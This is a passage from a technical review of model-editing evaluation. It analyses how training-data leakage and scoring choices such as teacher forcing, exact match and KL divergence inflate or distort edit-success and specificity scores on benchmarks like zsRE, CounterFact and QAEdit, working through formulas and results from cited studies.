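These results are strong, but they have the weakness that Das and colleagues identified. All the unseen datasets postdated the models' pretraining cutoff, so differences in the text could explain part of the separation. Lau and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because a difference in topic would not make helpful context harm a prediction.

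The method did not work well on leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected token at about 1% of positions. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets they had probably seen scored close to material from 2026. Part of the reason is that a very capable model predicts common text correctly with or without help, which leaves few changes to count. CounterFact would probably cause the same problem, since most words in its templates are easy to predict and only the false answer is surprising.

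### Has anyone checked zsRE or CounterFact?

Neither dataset seems to have a published audit. The main public record of contamination is a database that researchers compiled for a 2024 workshop. The report on it by Sainz and colleagues covers 566 entries on 91 datasets, as of June 2024. It does not list zsRE, CounterFact or MQuAKE as either contaminated or clean. The database has stayed open to new entries since then.

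The absence of editing datasets from the entries is only weak evidence that models haven't trained on them. Only 23 people contributed, and most of the entries concern popular general benchmarks. Model editing is a small field, and developers have no reason to report a model's score on its datasets.

The report does list two related datasets. It lists Natural Questions, the source of zsRE's unrelated questions, as contaminated for GPT-3 and two Google models, FLAN and GLaM. It also lists LAMA, a 2019 test of factual knowledge from which ParaRel took its relations, as present in C4, a widely used web corpus. The report counts any overlap above 0% as contamination, so these entries could reflect a handful of items, but they do show that collections of short factual prompts get into training text.

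### What exposure can do to a score

Even proof that a model had trained on CounterFact would not show how much this training had changed its answers. Singh (2026) measured such an effect experimentally in *LeakScale*, using new programming tasks he created.

Each of 2,048 tasks leaves out one value and offers four candidates for it. Only one makes the program work as intended, and nothing in the task reveals which, so a model that hasn't seen the answer has a 25% chance of choosing correctly. Singh split the tasks into two halves and, for each model and programming language, trained a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights) on the answers to each half. Each answer appeared 64 times in training, 32 times in each of two formats. Singh could then compare accuracy on the same task with and without exposure to its answer, which removes differences in task difficulty from the comparison.

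| Model and language | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain, in points | Gain when reworded | Gain when names in the task change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

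Exposure raised accuracy in every case, and rewording the task hardly reduced the gain. The size of the gain varied without an obvious pattern, with the larger model gaining more in SQL and the smaller one in Python. It also depends on the set-up, because Singh applied the adapters at only 28% to 44% of their strength. Singh acknowledges that training a finished model on leaked answers is different from including them once in trillions of tokens of web text. In experiments he cites, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the effect of leaked mathematics tests grew with the number of copies in the training data.

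A model cannot work out LeakScale's or CounterFact's answers from general knowledge. Singh's results therefore suggest that a model can learn such arbitrary pairings, and that the effect can carry over to rewordings. But CounterFact's answers are false, and the model has seen the true ones many times, so a few copies of the file would probably change its top answer less often than 64 repetitions did here. They could still make the edit easier.

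## How does leakage change edit-success scores?

Leakage can raise an edit-success score in two ways. If the unedited model already gives the new answer, the test counts a success that the edit did not cause. If training has made the new answer more likely, but not the model's top answer, a smaller change to the model may be enough to produce it. Leakage can also lower the score, because text that contains the new answer often repeats the old one, which may make the old answer harder to replace. Only the first of these effects is easy to calculate.

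### When the model already gives the new answer

Let $k$ be the share of edits whose new answer the unedited model already gives, which is the exposure rate written as a fraction. Let $s$ be the editor's success rate on the remaining edits. If edits never break an answer that was already right, the reported score is

$$R = k + (1-k)s .$$

Suppose $k = 0.46$, the rate Tang and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on the real changes in MQuAKE-T, and the editor succeeds on half of the facts the model did not know. Out of 100 edits, 46 would pass without editing. The editor succeeds on 27 of the other 54, so the reported score is 0.73 instead of 0.50.

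The inflation is $R - s = k(1-s)$, which means that weak editors gain the most:

| True success rate $s$ | Reported score at $k = 0.46$ | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Known answers also make editors look more alike. At $k = 0.46$, editors with true success rates of 0.50 and 0.70 score 0.73 and 0.84, so a gap of 0.20 shrinks to about 0.11. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-k$. For Mistral-7B, which answered 76% of the same questions, it would be less than 0.05. The better editor still scores higher on average, but a small test could easily miss the difference, because only the unknown facts can separate the two. At $k = 0.46$, a researcher needs about 1.85 times as many edits to test the same number of unknown facts.

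These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for MQuAKE-T's own edits, since the measured rates probably come from its multi-step questions.

When a study reports the pre-edit baseline, a reader can solve the formula for the corrected score, $s = (R-k)/(1-k)$. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports Llama-2-7B's scores before and after editing on three common datasets: recent Wikidata facts, zsRE and WikiBio, which is based on biographies. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the reported post-edit score and the second is the corrected one.

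| | Recent Wikidata facts | zsRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 47.4% | 37.5% | 61.4% |
| FT-L (fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes) | 56.3% → 16.9% | 53.8% → 26.1% | 66.7% → 13.8% |
| MEMIT | 97.1% → 94.5% | 95.9% → 93.4% | 94.7% → 86.2% |
| ROME | 97.4% → 95.0% | 96.9% → 95.0% | 95.9% → 89.4% |

FT-L seems to get two thirds of the WikiBio edits right, but it fixed only about one in seven of the answers that were wrong before editing. Correcting for answers that were already right hardly changes the results for ROME and MEMIT. This correction is only a rough guide if the scores give credit for partly correct answers, as many editing scores do.

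The formula also assumes that editing leaves correct answers intact, which is not always true. If it held, no editor could score below the pre-edit baseline. But when Liu and colleagues made 2,000 zsRE edits to GPT-2 XL with WISE, an editor that keeps new facts in a side memory, edit success fell from 23.7% to 9.1%. If an editor breaks a share $b$ of the known answers, the score becomes

$$R = k(1-b) + (1-k)s .$$

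Long runs of edits can push $b$ close to 1. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 successive MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8b, and under realistic scoring the model then gave none of the new zsRE answers, including any it had known before the edits. Leaked answers therefore inflate scores most when the editor does little damage, as in tests that reset the model after each edit.

### Testing only what the model got wrong

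A researcher can bring $k$ close to zero by removing every question the model already answers. Yang and colleagues did this for QAEdit, their dataset of 19,249 questions: 11,313 from TriviaQA, 4,326 from SimpleQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions.

| Model | Questions kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 12,715 | 33.9% |
| Mistral-7b | 10,213 | 46.9% |
| Llama-3-8b | 10,467 | 45.6% |

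Without the filter, $k$ would have equaled the share removed. GRACE, an editor that stores new facts in an external codebook, corrected only 1.8% of Llama-3-8b's wrong answers under realistic scoring. At the same success rate, it would have scored about 47% on the full dataset. ROME would have risen from 69% to 83%.

Huang and colleagues also filtered their new benchmark, HalluEditBench. They turned Wikidata facts into questions, found more than 12,000 that each of three models answered wrongly, and sampled about 2,000 per model. All pre-edit scores on these questions are therefore zero.

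A filter like this checks only one wording of each question. In Huang and colleagues' tests, models that had failed every original question still got some of the rephrased versions right. A model's generalization score can therefore be above zero before any edit, even when its edit-success score is zero. Filtering also leaves each model with a different set of questions. Llama-2-7b-chat keeps about 2,200 more QAEdit questions than Llama-3-8b does, and many of the extra ones are probably easier, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable.

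Huang and colleagues present the filter as a remedy for misleading scores, and one of their examples is FT-M, another form of fine-tuning. It scored close to 100% on the three older datasets but only around 60% on HalluEditBench, for both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Known answers cannot explain that drop, because if $R = 1$, then $s = 1$ for any $k$ below 1, so FT-M must also have succeeded on the facts that Llama-2-7B did not know. A difference in the facts or in the scoring is a more likely cause.

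### How much of the zsRE baseline is knowledge?

Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 38.1% on zsRE before any edit, but $k = 0.38$ would be wrong in the formula because teacher forcing gives credit for partly correct answers.

Liu and colleagues found that this score barely reflects whether a model can answer a question correctly. They asked Llama 3 a sample of zsRE's unrelated questions and used another language model to grade its replies. Under teacher forcing, Llama 3 predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens for the questions it got right and 37.6% for those it got wrong.

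The baseline score of an unedited model falls sharply when the model has to produce the answer itself. Pohl and colleagues scored unedited models on zsRE first by token match, then by whether the expected answer appeared in 20 generated tokens. GPT-J dropped from 27.8% to 6.6%, and GPT-2 XL from 23.9% to 4.9%. These scores seem to cover all the prompts in a record, including the unrelated questions, so they are not baselines for edit success alone.

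Partial matches can also hide an editor's effect. On MQuAKE's multi-step questions, MEMIT raised GPT-J's token score only from 20.4% to 21.1%, but it raised accuracy from 5.0% to 15.3% when the model had to generate the answer.

Studies also differ in their zsRE targets. In Meng and colleagues' version, the new answers are true. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) follows Yao and colleagues in using an alternative answer as the target. In their tests, the unedited Llama-2-7B-chat gave the original answer 20.9% of the time and the alternative 4.3%. Huang and colleagues also cite Yao and colleagues as their source for zsRE, so much of their 37.5% baseline may consist of partial matches.

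$k$ on zsRE could range from about 4% to 38%, depending on the version and the scoring. For an editor with a true success rate of 0.5, a $k$ in that range would inflate the score by 2 to 19 points.

### Why counterfactual edits gain less

On CounterFact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's pre-edit baseline is 7.6%. Since $k(1-s)$ cannot exceed $k$, answers that passed before the edit can add at most 7.6 points to a score. They add almost nothing for a strong editor. MEMIT scored 97.4% on this test, and correcting for the baseline lowers that by 0.2 points.

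A model's baseline does not show whether it was trained on the dataset. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the baseline was 7.6% for Llama 3, 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21.7% for GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL is the only one of the three that cannot have trained on CounterFact, yet it has the highest baseline because it learned fewer of the true answers.

Ma and colleagues counted how often unedited models produce the false answers. They asked each model directly, then again with an instruction and worked examples.

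| Unedited model | True answer | False answer | True answer, with examples | False answer, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 18.2% | 0.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-J | 29.5% | 1.2% | 47.9% | 2.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 31.8% | 1.1% | 57.0% | 2.4% |

Llama 2 came out in 2023 and is the only one of these models that could have trained on CounterFact. It does not give the dataset's false answers noticeably more often than the others. This is some evidence against heavy exposure, but a few copies of the file in its training data could still have made the false answers more likely.

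The baseline cannot show whether a familiar false answer is easier to install. Edit success on the original prompt is not much help either, because it is already close to its maximum and leakage could raise it only slightly. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual probability comparison with an exact token match and tested nine editors on Llama 3. All nine still scored between 95.6% and 98.4% on CounterFact. Success on reworded prompts and the size of the weight change needed would be better measures.

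*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) hints that edits are more likely to last when the new answer is familiar. It examines individual edits by hand after the edited model was trained further. The edits that disappeared tended to involve rarer words, such as "Lecanorales". Some edits that had failed at first started working after the extra training, and their targets were common words. The paper suggests that edits made together had interfered with one another, and that further training erased the conflicting ones.

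This is weak evidence about leakage because it comes from selected examples and concerns how common the answer is in general. A leaked dataset would make a particular pairing familiar, such as Gazi University with Glasgow, but "Glasgow" is a common word with or without leakage.

### Well-known facts can resist change

The more often a model has read the old fact, the harder it may be to replace. Ma and colleagues looked for this effect in 2024, when Llama 2 was a standard test model. They divided the CounterFact records by popularity, which they measured in three ways:

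- the number of monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page
- the number of links the subject has in Wikidata
- the number of two-step paths between the subject and the object in Wikidata

They then edited the facts with ROME and MEMIT. Success on the original prompts stayed high and fell only slightly as popularity rose, but it fell much more on reworded prompts. For the most popular facts, ROME's success was about 14, 21 and 9 points below its average on the three measures, and MEMIT's was about 11, 13 and 7 points below.

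Ma and colleagues' other tests suggest that an edit often suppresses the old answer without erasing it. In one test, they preceded the original prompt with the subject's Wikipedia profile, with the old answer removed. ROME's success on Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 99.9% to 55.7%, and the old answer came back in 26.3% of outputs. A fact that appeared more often in the training data would presumably come back more easily.

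Standard tests may underestimate this resistance because most benchmark facts are obscure. According to Ma and colleagues, the entities in CounterFact and zsRE mostly get hundreds or thousands of page views a month, while those in two ordinary question-answering datasets get tens of thousands.

Popularity is only a rough proxy for what a model was trained on. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and labelled the people, places and other entities mentioned in the text, including indirect mentions such as "the team". They could then count directly how often France and Paris, for example, appeared together in the training data.

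Their editing experiment worked as follows.

1. They took questions that the largest model had answered correctly at some point in training, such as the capital of France.
2. For each one they picked up to 50 false answers of the right type that also appeared alongside the subject in Wikipedia, such as Rome.
3. They put the false fact in front of the prompt: "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is".
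4. They counted a success if the model continued with "Rome".

Gottesman and colleagues called a subject and answer a frequent pair if they appeared together in at least 100 training steps, and a rare pair if they did so in 1 to 10. Edits worked best when the subject and the old answer were a rare pair. Early in training, 58% to 78% of edits succeeded, but after about one pass through the data, frequent pairs became harder to edit. Among facts that the model had alternately got right and wrong during training, those that had flipped more often were easier to edit.

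More surprisingly, edits worked less well when the subject and the false answer often appeared together. If familiarity with a pair always made an edit easier, these edits should have worked better.

One possible explanation is that Wikipedia mentions France and Rome together in sentences about wars, treaties and popes, none of which call Rome the capital of France. These sentences may even help the model learn how the two are really related. A leaked CounterFact file, by contrast, contains Rome as the answer to the prompt about France's capital. In Singh's LeakScale experiments, training on arbitrary pairings of this kind made models more likely to choose them.

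There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to editors such as ROME. Gottesman and colleagues changed the prompt rather than the weights. Their models were small and trained on the same encyclopedia up to six times. The results are also correlations, and subjects that often appear with one answer probably differ from the rest in other ways.

### Does leakage raise or lower the score overall?

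The two effects can be put in one formula. Let $s_0$ be the editor's success rate on a model that has seen neither the dataset nor the facts behind it, and let $s$ be its success rate on the facts that an exposed model still gets wrong. Exposure then changes the reported score by

$$R - s_0 = k(1-s) - (s_0 - s).$$

The first term is the gain in score from answers the model already gives. The second is the loss from resistance to editing, which becomes a gain if exposure makes the new answers easier to install.

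For an editor with $s = 0.5$, the first term is 23 points on a set of real updates with $k = 0.46$, so resistance would have to lower the score by more than 23 points to outweigh it. Leakage therefore probably inflates scores on real updates. On CounterFact, where $k = 0.076$, the first term is less than 4 points, which is smaller than the drops that Ma and colleagues found for popular facts. Leakage could therefore lower a CounterFact score, unless familiarity with the false answers offsets the drop.

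The direction of the effect also depends on what leaked. More Wikipedia text mostly strengthens the true answers, which should make counterfactual edits harder. The CounterFact file contains both the true and the counterfactual answers, so training on it could make edits easier or harder. To find out which, researchers would need to make the same edits to two copies of one model, only one of them trained on the file. Nobody seems to have done this for an editing dataset.

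### Scoring can matter more than leakage

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues showed that the choice of scoring method can change results more than most plausible amounts of leakage would. Realistic scoring cut average edit success from about 96% to 44% on zsRE, 56% on CounterFact and 39% on QAEdit.

To find out why, they edited Llama-3-8b on 3,000 QAEdit questions and varied the scoring. The table below arranges their results so that each row adds one change to the row above.

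| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Add an instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Replace teacher forcing with free generation | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Have a language model judge the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Let the output run to a natural stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

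The instruction is a short request to answer the question, and Yang and colleagues note that such instructions usually help the unedited Llama 3. Yet GRACE's score more than halves, which suggests that its edits depend on the exact prompt. GRACE had the highest edit success of seven methods when Huang and colleagues tested with the same questions they had used for editing.

Free generation lowers every editor's score, and the judge lowers it again by removing credit for answers that are only partly right.

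For most editors, scores drop the most when the model can keep generating past the length of the expected answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. Another answer began with the right date for April Fools' Day and then said that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Part of this drop depends on how strict the judge is, because its instructions count a correct answer as wrong if the model keeps repeating it, even though a reader could still learn the right name from it.

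The size of each step depends on the order of the changes. Without the instruction, switching to free generation lowers MEMIT's score by only 3.6 points instead of 12.1, while letting the output run on lowers it by 42.5 points instead of 17.5. The table shows that all four changes matter, but none accounts for a fixed share of the total drop.

Teacher forcing and cutting the output to length reveal information about the answer only during the test, so none of this is training-data leakage. The model, its training data and the questions are the same in every row, and the model got every question wrong before the edit.

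In 2025, Liu and colleagues found another weakness that has no obvious link to leakage. They edited Llama 3 with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" and then tested it with the same prompt ending in "is not". With MEMIT, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary CounterFact prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. Standard edit-success scores don't test negated prompts.

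Yang and colleagues' averages also allow a rough comparison of the effects of leakage and scoring. Under realistic scoring, editors did about 5 points better on zsRE than on QAEdit. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to QAEdit's harder questions, but they filtered only QAEdit. If the models had already given the new answer to 8% of the zsRE questions, the formula would produce the same gap even if the two benchmarks were equally difficult. The change in scoring had a much larger effect, lowering zsRE scores by 52 points.

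Leakage still matters when scoring is more realistic. At $k = 0.46$, an editor with a success rate of 96% gains only 2 points from answers the model already gives. If the editor's true success rate under realistic scoring is 44%, those answers add 26 points.

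## How does leakage change specificity scores?

Specificity tests work only if the model already knows the neighbouring facts, such as that the Turkish Red Crescent has its headquarters in Ankara. A model that trained on more of the text behind a dataset therefore starts with a higher specificity score, and usually still has a higher one after the edit. A reader who sees only the final score may credit the editing method with what the model learned in training.

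In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues examined this dependence using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Three ways to score a neighbouring fact

The usual specificity scores use the same kinds of check as edit success. One of zsRE's unrelated questions is "Who played Desmond Doss' father in Hacksaw Ridge?", and the listed answer is "Hugo Weaving". Exact match requires the edited model to generate those words, while token match gives credit for each token the model predicts correctly under teacher forcing. On CounterFact, the preference measure requires only that the old object (Ankara) is still more probable than the new one (Glasgow).

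Recent papers still use the easier measures. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) scores CounterFact by preference, and *MuEdit* (2026) scores zsRE by whether the listed answer is the model's top choice. (*MuEdit* calls this "locality" and uses "specificity" for edit success.) Few papers use exact match, and Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because every method scores so low on it.

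All three measures fail to account for the model's answer before the edit, so the result depends partly on whether the model could already give the listed answer.

### What an unedited model scores

Liu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5-nano, to compare the unedited Llama 3's answers with the listed answers to 2,000 neighbouring questions from each dataset. Llama 3's answers matched 33% of the listed answers in zsRE and 51% in CounterFact. The researchers then scored the questions with matching answers separately from the rest.

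| Dataset and measure | Questions where Llama 3 agreed | Questions where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| zsRE, exact match | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| zsRE, token match | 40.6% | 37.6% |
| CounterFact, exact match | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| CounterFact, preference | 97.6% | 81.2% |

Every score is higher where the model agreed, but the size of the difference varies widely between scores. Exact match on zsRE is close to zero even for questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, because Llama 3 rarely uses the exact wording of the listed answer.

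Where the model disagreed, the preference score is still far above the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues attribute this to biases unrelated to the question, such as one answer being more fluent. The prompts can also reveal the answer. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) includes a CounterFact record that changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The record's ten neighbourhood prompts are about eight French people, and three of the prompts are about François Bayrou. A model with no information about Melchior de Vogüé, one of the eight, could still guess from his name that he spoke French.

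Token match is a poor test of damage because it hardly depends on what the model knows. If edits erased everything Llama 3 knew about zsRE's unrelated questions, and it then scored on all of them as it now does on the ones it gets wrong, token match would fall only from 38.6% to 37.6%. On CounterFact, a similar total loss of knowledge would lower the preference score from about 90% to 81%, unless the edits also pushed the model towards the new objects.

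### How much a better-informed model gains

Let $q$ be the share of neighbouring facts that the unedited model knows, $a$ its score on those facts and $b$ its score on the rest. Its pre-edit baseline is

$$B = qa + (1-q)b .$$

For the preference measure on CounterFact, the weighted average is $0.51 \times 97.6 + 0.49 \times 81.2 = 89.6\%$, close to the 89.3% that Liu and colleagues measured for the unedited model in their main experiment.

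If a later model had learned 90% of the neighbouring facts, its baseline would be $0.90 \times 97.6 + 0.10 \times 81.2$, or 96.0%. The score would rise by more than 6 points even though no editor had improved. By the same calculation, exact match on CounterFact would rise from 18% to 32%, and token match on zsRE only from 38.6% to 40.3%, starting from a known share of 33%.

This is a calculation, not an experiment. It assumes that the later model would score the same on newly learned facts as Llama 3 does on the facts it knows, but the facts Llama 3 knows may be easier. It also treats agreement with the listed answer as knowledge, although a chat model may know a fact and still complete the sentence differently.

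Even so, a 6-point gain from using a model with more factual knowledge would be large by the standards of the field. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3, eight locate-then-edit methods had preference scores between 83.9% and 87.9% after 2,000 CounterFact edits, a range of only 4 points. The gain would matter little in a comparison of editors on one model, where all of them share the same baseline, but it could easily mislead someone who compares an older editor tested on GPT-J with a newer one tested on a 2025 model.

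Specificity scores can differ between models even without leakage, because the models' scores differ before editing. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made single edits with ROME to three models that predate CounterFact, so none can have trained on it. Before any edit, the preference score was 75% for GPT-2 medium and 83% for GPT-J, which has about 17 times as many parameters. After editing, the scores were 72% and 79%. The 8-point gap before editing accounts for the entire 7-point gap afterward, so GPT-J's higher score doesn't show that ROME is more specific on the larger model. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues give a similar warning about their results on a harder version of the test.

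Subtracting the baseline is a simple improvement. Liu and colleagues' results for MEMIT, with 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, show how much it can change:

| Model | Preference before editing | After editing | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.8% | 73.3% | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 73.9% | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 89.3% | 87.7% | 1.6 |

GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5 end up with nearly the same score, but Qwen2.5 lost far more to get there.

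The loss still depends somewhat on the baseline, because a model can lose only preferences that were right to begin with. If an edit turns a share $d$ of right preferences wrong and a share $u$ of wrong ones right, the loss is

$$Bd - (1-B)u .$$

With $d = u = 0.10$, a model with a baseline of 80% loses 6 points and one with a baseline of 95% loses 9. Leakage can therefore raise the specificity score and also increase the drop from baseline, so the same editor can look better or worse depending on which figure a paper reports. But this effect explains little of the difference between GPT-2 XL's loss and Qwen2.5's. If $d = u$, the rate that reproduces GPT-2 XL's loss predicts a loss of about 6 points for Qwen2.5, half of what it actually lost.

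These calculations cover leakage of the true facts. The effect of training on the CounterFact file itself is harder to predict. The Darrieux record contains "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is" without an answer, and both "English" and "French" appear in its other fields. A model trained on that text might link Blum with either language, so the baseline could rise or fall.

### Do well-known neighbours survive edits better?

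So far the calculation assumes that an edit does equal damage to well-known and little-known facts. The preference measure cannot test this assumption properly, because it records only which of two objects is ahead. Imagine an edit that makes Glasgow ten times as probable on two neighbouring prompts, without changing Ankara's probability:

| Neighbouring fact | Ankara | Glasgow before | Glasgow after | Result |
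|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.010 | Pass |
| Barely known | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.020 | Fail |

The edit had the same effect on Glasgow's probability in both cases, but only the second counts as damage. More training on true text would widen the gap between the probabilities of Ankara and Glasgow, which would protect the specificity score even if it made the fact no more resistant to the edit.

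The evidence conflicts on whether well-known facts are harder to disturb. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) suggests that they are. In its experiment on OLMo-2 7B, removing the weight components to which the model's predictions were least sensitive on average changed accuracy on the most frequent kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, by a few points at most. Accuracy on the least frequent kinds, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% relative to the original model. But the experiment removed weights without installing any new fact, and the frequency ranking came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. It also compared different kinds of fact, and a company's chief executive may be harder to recall for reasons other than frequency.

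Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, found the opposite. They built a network of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata and fine-tuned four models from the Qwen and Gemma families on false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France. They then retested each model on facts up to five links away that it had answered correctly before. All four models got facts with popular answers wrong more often than facts with rare ones. Similar names explained few of these errors.

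Their measure of popularity is the number of facts in the network that share an answer, not how often the model read a particular fact. A popular answer is also easier to guess, so some of the "known" facts may have been lucky guesses that any disturbance to the model would change. The method was also very destructive. After 100 CounterFact updates, Qwen3.5-9B gave wrong answers to 90% of the unrelated questions it had previously answered correctly. A locate-then-edit method might affect popular facts differently.

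A third result shows no detectable relationship between a model's earlier familiarity with a fact and whether it loses that fact during an update. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), fine-tuning taught a model the identifier codes of terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary in biology, but the model lost some codes it had known before. Neither its hidden knowledge of a code before fine-tuning nor the term's popularity in training text predicted which codes it would lose. Codes that appeared in the fine-tuning data were 90% less likely to degrade.

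Only one of the relevant studies used a locate-then-edit method. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained small GPT-2-style models on invented facts, which gave them full control over what the models learned, and then edited the facts with ROME. The edited models still correctly answered at least 99% of questions that shared only the relation with the edited fact, but between 17% and 57% of questions about the same subject. CounterFact's neighbours have different subjects from the edited fact, so they belong to the group that ROME damages least. Extra knowledge may therefore have little damage to prevent, and the preference score does not cover other facts about Gazi University itself.

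Among facts about the same subject, those with smoother representations were more likely to survive the edit. Takahashi and colleagues defined smoothness by how far a fact's representation moved during the edit, relative to how far the subject's moved. When a fact's representation moves more, the model's answer will naturally change more often, so this result does little to support the idea that well-learned facts are robust. The models had also learned nearly all the facts almost perfectly, so the experiment could not compare strong and weak knowledge.

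How well the model has learned the original fact may also affect specificity. In most of Takahashi and colleagues' models, edits that changed the subject's representation more also did more damage elsewhere. Ma and colleagues suggest that editing weakly learned facts is less likely to cause side effects. They found many such facts in the benchmarks, with the original answer no more probable than the new one in 16% of the CounterFact samples and 43% of the zsRE samples. If further training strengthens the original fact, an editing method may have to make a larger change and disturb more neighbouring facts.

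With evidence this mixed, there is no good basis for adding a bonus for better survival to the calculation, or for subtracting one.

### Comparing the model with itself

Yao and colleagues' version of specificity already compares the edited model's answers with the unedited model's instead of with listed answers. Liu and colleagues make a finer comparison, using the probabilities of the next token immediately after a neighbouring question. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of token $w$ before the edit and $P'(w)$ its probability afterwards. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

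$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P') = \sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{P'(w)} .$$

It is zero if the edit changed nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The other measure is top-$k$ overlap. If $S_k$ and $S'_k$ are the $k$ most probable tokens before and after the edit, the overlap is

$$\frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{k} .$$

Take the prompt about the Turkish Red Crescent, and imagine a vocabulary of only four tokens:

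| Next token | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ankara | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Istanbul | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Turkey | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Glasgow | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The preference measure gives a perfect score because Ankara is still more probable than Glasgow, even though Glasgow is six times more probable than before. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is $0.112 + 0.122 + 0.061 - 0.090$, or about 0.20. The top-1 overlap is 100% because Ankara is first both times. The top-2 overlap is 50% because Glasgow has replaced Istanbul in second place.

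If the unedited model had instead ranked Istanbul first and the edit had changed nothing, the answer would fail exact match, even though the KL divergence would be 0 and every overlap would be 100%.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already used KL divergence on CounterFact's neighbours in 2023, because the preference measure misses changes to any token other than the two objects. They also made the test harder by putting the edited fact in front of each prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". ROME's preference score on GPT-J fell from 79% on the ordinary prompts to 33% on these. The unedited model's score also fell, from 83% to 63%, so a good part of the drop came from the added sentence rather than the edit.

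KL values are hard to interpret on their own. For MEMIT, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report a value of about one millionth on GPT-J, while Liu and colleagues report 0.43 on Llama 3. Most of that gap probably comes from averaging the values differently, though the models and numbers of edits also differ. Liu and colleagues added top-$k$ overlap partly because percentages are more familiar.

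### Does self-comparison detect damage better?

To test the measures, Liu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT. They varied $\lambda$, the strength of MEMIT's penalty for disturbing other knowledge, from 150 to 1.5 million. With a stronger penalty, the edits should disturb neighbouring facts less.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Preference | KL divergence | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
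| Unedited model | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 93.7% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 0.127 | 83.2% |
| 15,000 (the usual setting) | 87.7% | 0.431 | 73.8% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 0.539 | 71.2% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 70.8% |

Across the edited models, the preference score ranges only from 87.1% to 89.7%, while top-10 overlap ranges from 70.8% to 93.7%. At the usual setting, the preference score falls by less than 2 points, although about a quarter of the model's ten most likely next tokens change.

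The preference measure ranks the models in nearly the right order, except that it puts the most cautiously edited model slightly ahead of the unedited one. It works better on GPT-2 XL, where it fell from 77.8% to 68.4% over the same range of penalties, and on Qwen2.5, where it fell from 85.5% to 68.5%. The criticism that it barely changes therefore applies mainly to Llama 3, where edits also did less damage by the top-10 measure.

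The choice of measure matters more on zsRE. AdaEdit is another locate-then-edit method in the comparison:

| Llama 3 after 2,000 zsRE edits | Token match | Top-1 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 38.6% | 100% | 100% |
| MEMIT | 43.3% | 46.0% | 71.6% |
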